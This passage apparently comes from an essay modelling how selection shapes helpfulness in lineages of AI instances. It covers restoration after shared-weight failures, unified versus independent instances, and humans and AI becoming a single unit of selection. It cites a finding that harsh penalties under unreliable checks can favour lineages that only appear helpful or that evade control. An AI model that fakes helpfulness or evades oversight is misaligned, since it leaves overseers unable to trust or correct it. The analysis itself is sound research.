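Helping can also spread without regular rewards if people decide which instances to restore after a failure that hits the whole lineage, such as a fault in its shared weights. Suppose such failures happen in 2% of generations, helping reduces an instance's output by 5%, and agents can't restore themselves. If people restore every helpful instance and no others, then under Lo and Zhao's formula selection favours lineages whose instances help 40% of the time. If people judge correctly only 90% of the time, the figure falls to 28%. With the same 90% accuracy, it falls to 3% if agents can also restore themselves at a fifth of people's capacity.

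These figures assume that instances act independently, so a lineage always has some helpful instances for people to restore and others that grow faster in normal times. If all instances acted as one, the lineage couldn't spread its risk, and selection would favour either always helping or never helping. With the same failure rate, the same reduction in growth from helping, and no self-restoration, a united lineage would always help if people judged correctly 95% of the time and never help if they judged correctly 90% of the time. A small decline in people's judgement could therefore affect a united lineage much more than one whose instances act independently.

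People may also stop checking which instances helped, because checking takes work and everyone benefits from the results, including those who leave it to others. Lo and Zhao find that when checks are unreliable, strong penalties can favour lineages that only appear helpful or that evade control, so harsher penalties don't necessarily solve the problem.

People could also become members of the group. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) suggests that growing dependence between people and AI could turn them into a single unit of selection. Rainey had earlier described how such units might reproduce. Parents, who already pass on their genes, could also copy their AI's algorithms to a device for each child. An AI that helped its family raise more children would then leave more copies of itself. This would give it a stake in that family's success, but not in the success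 of other families.
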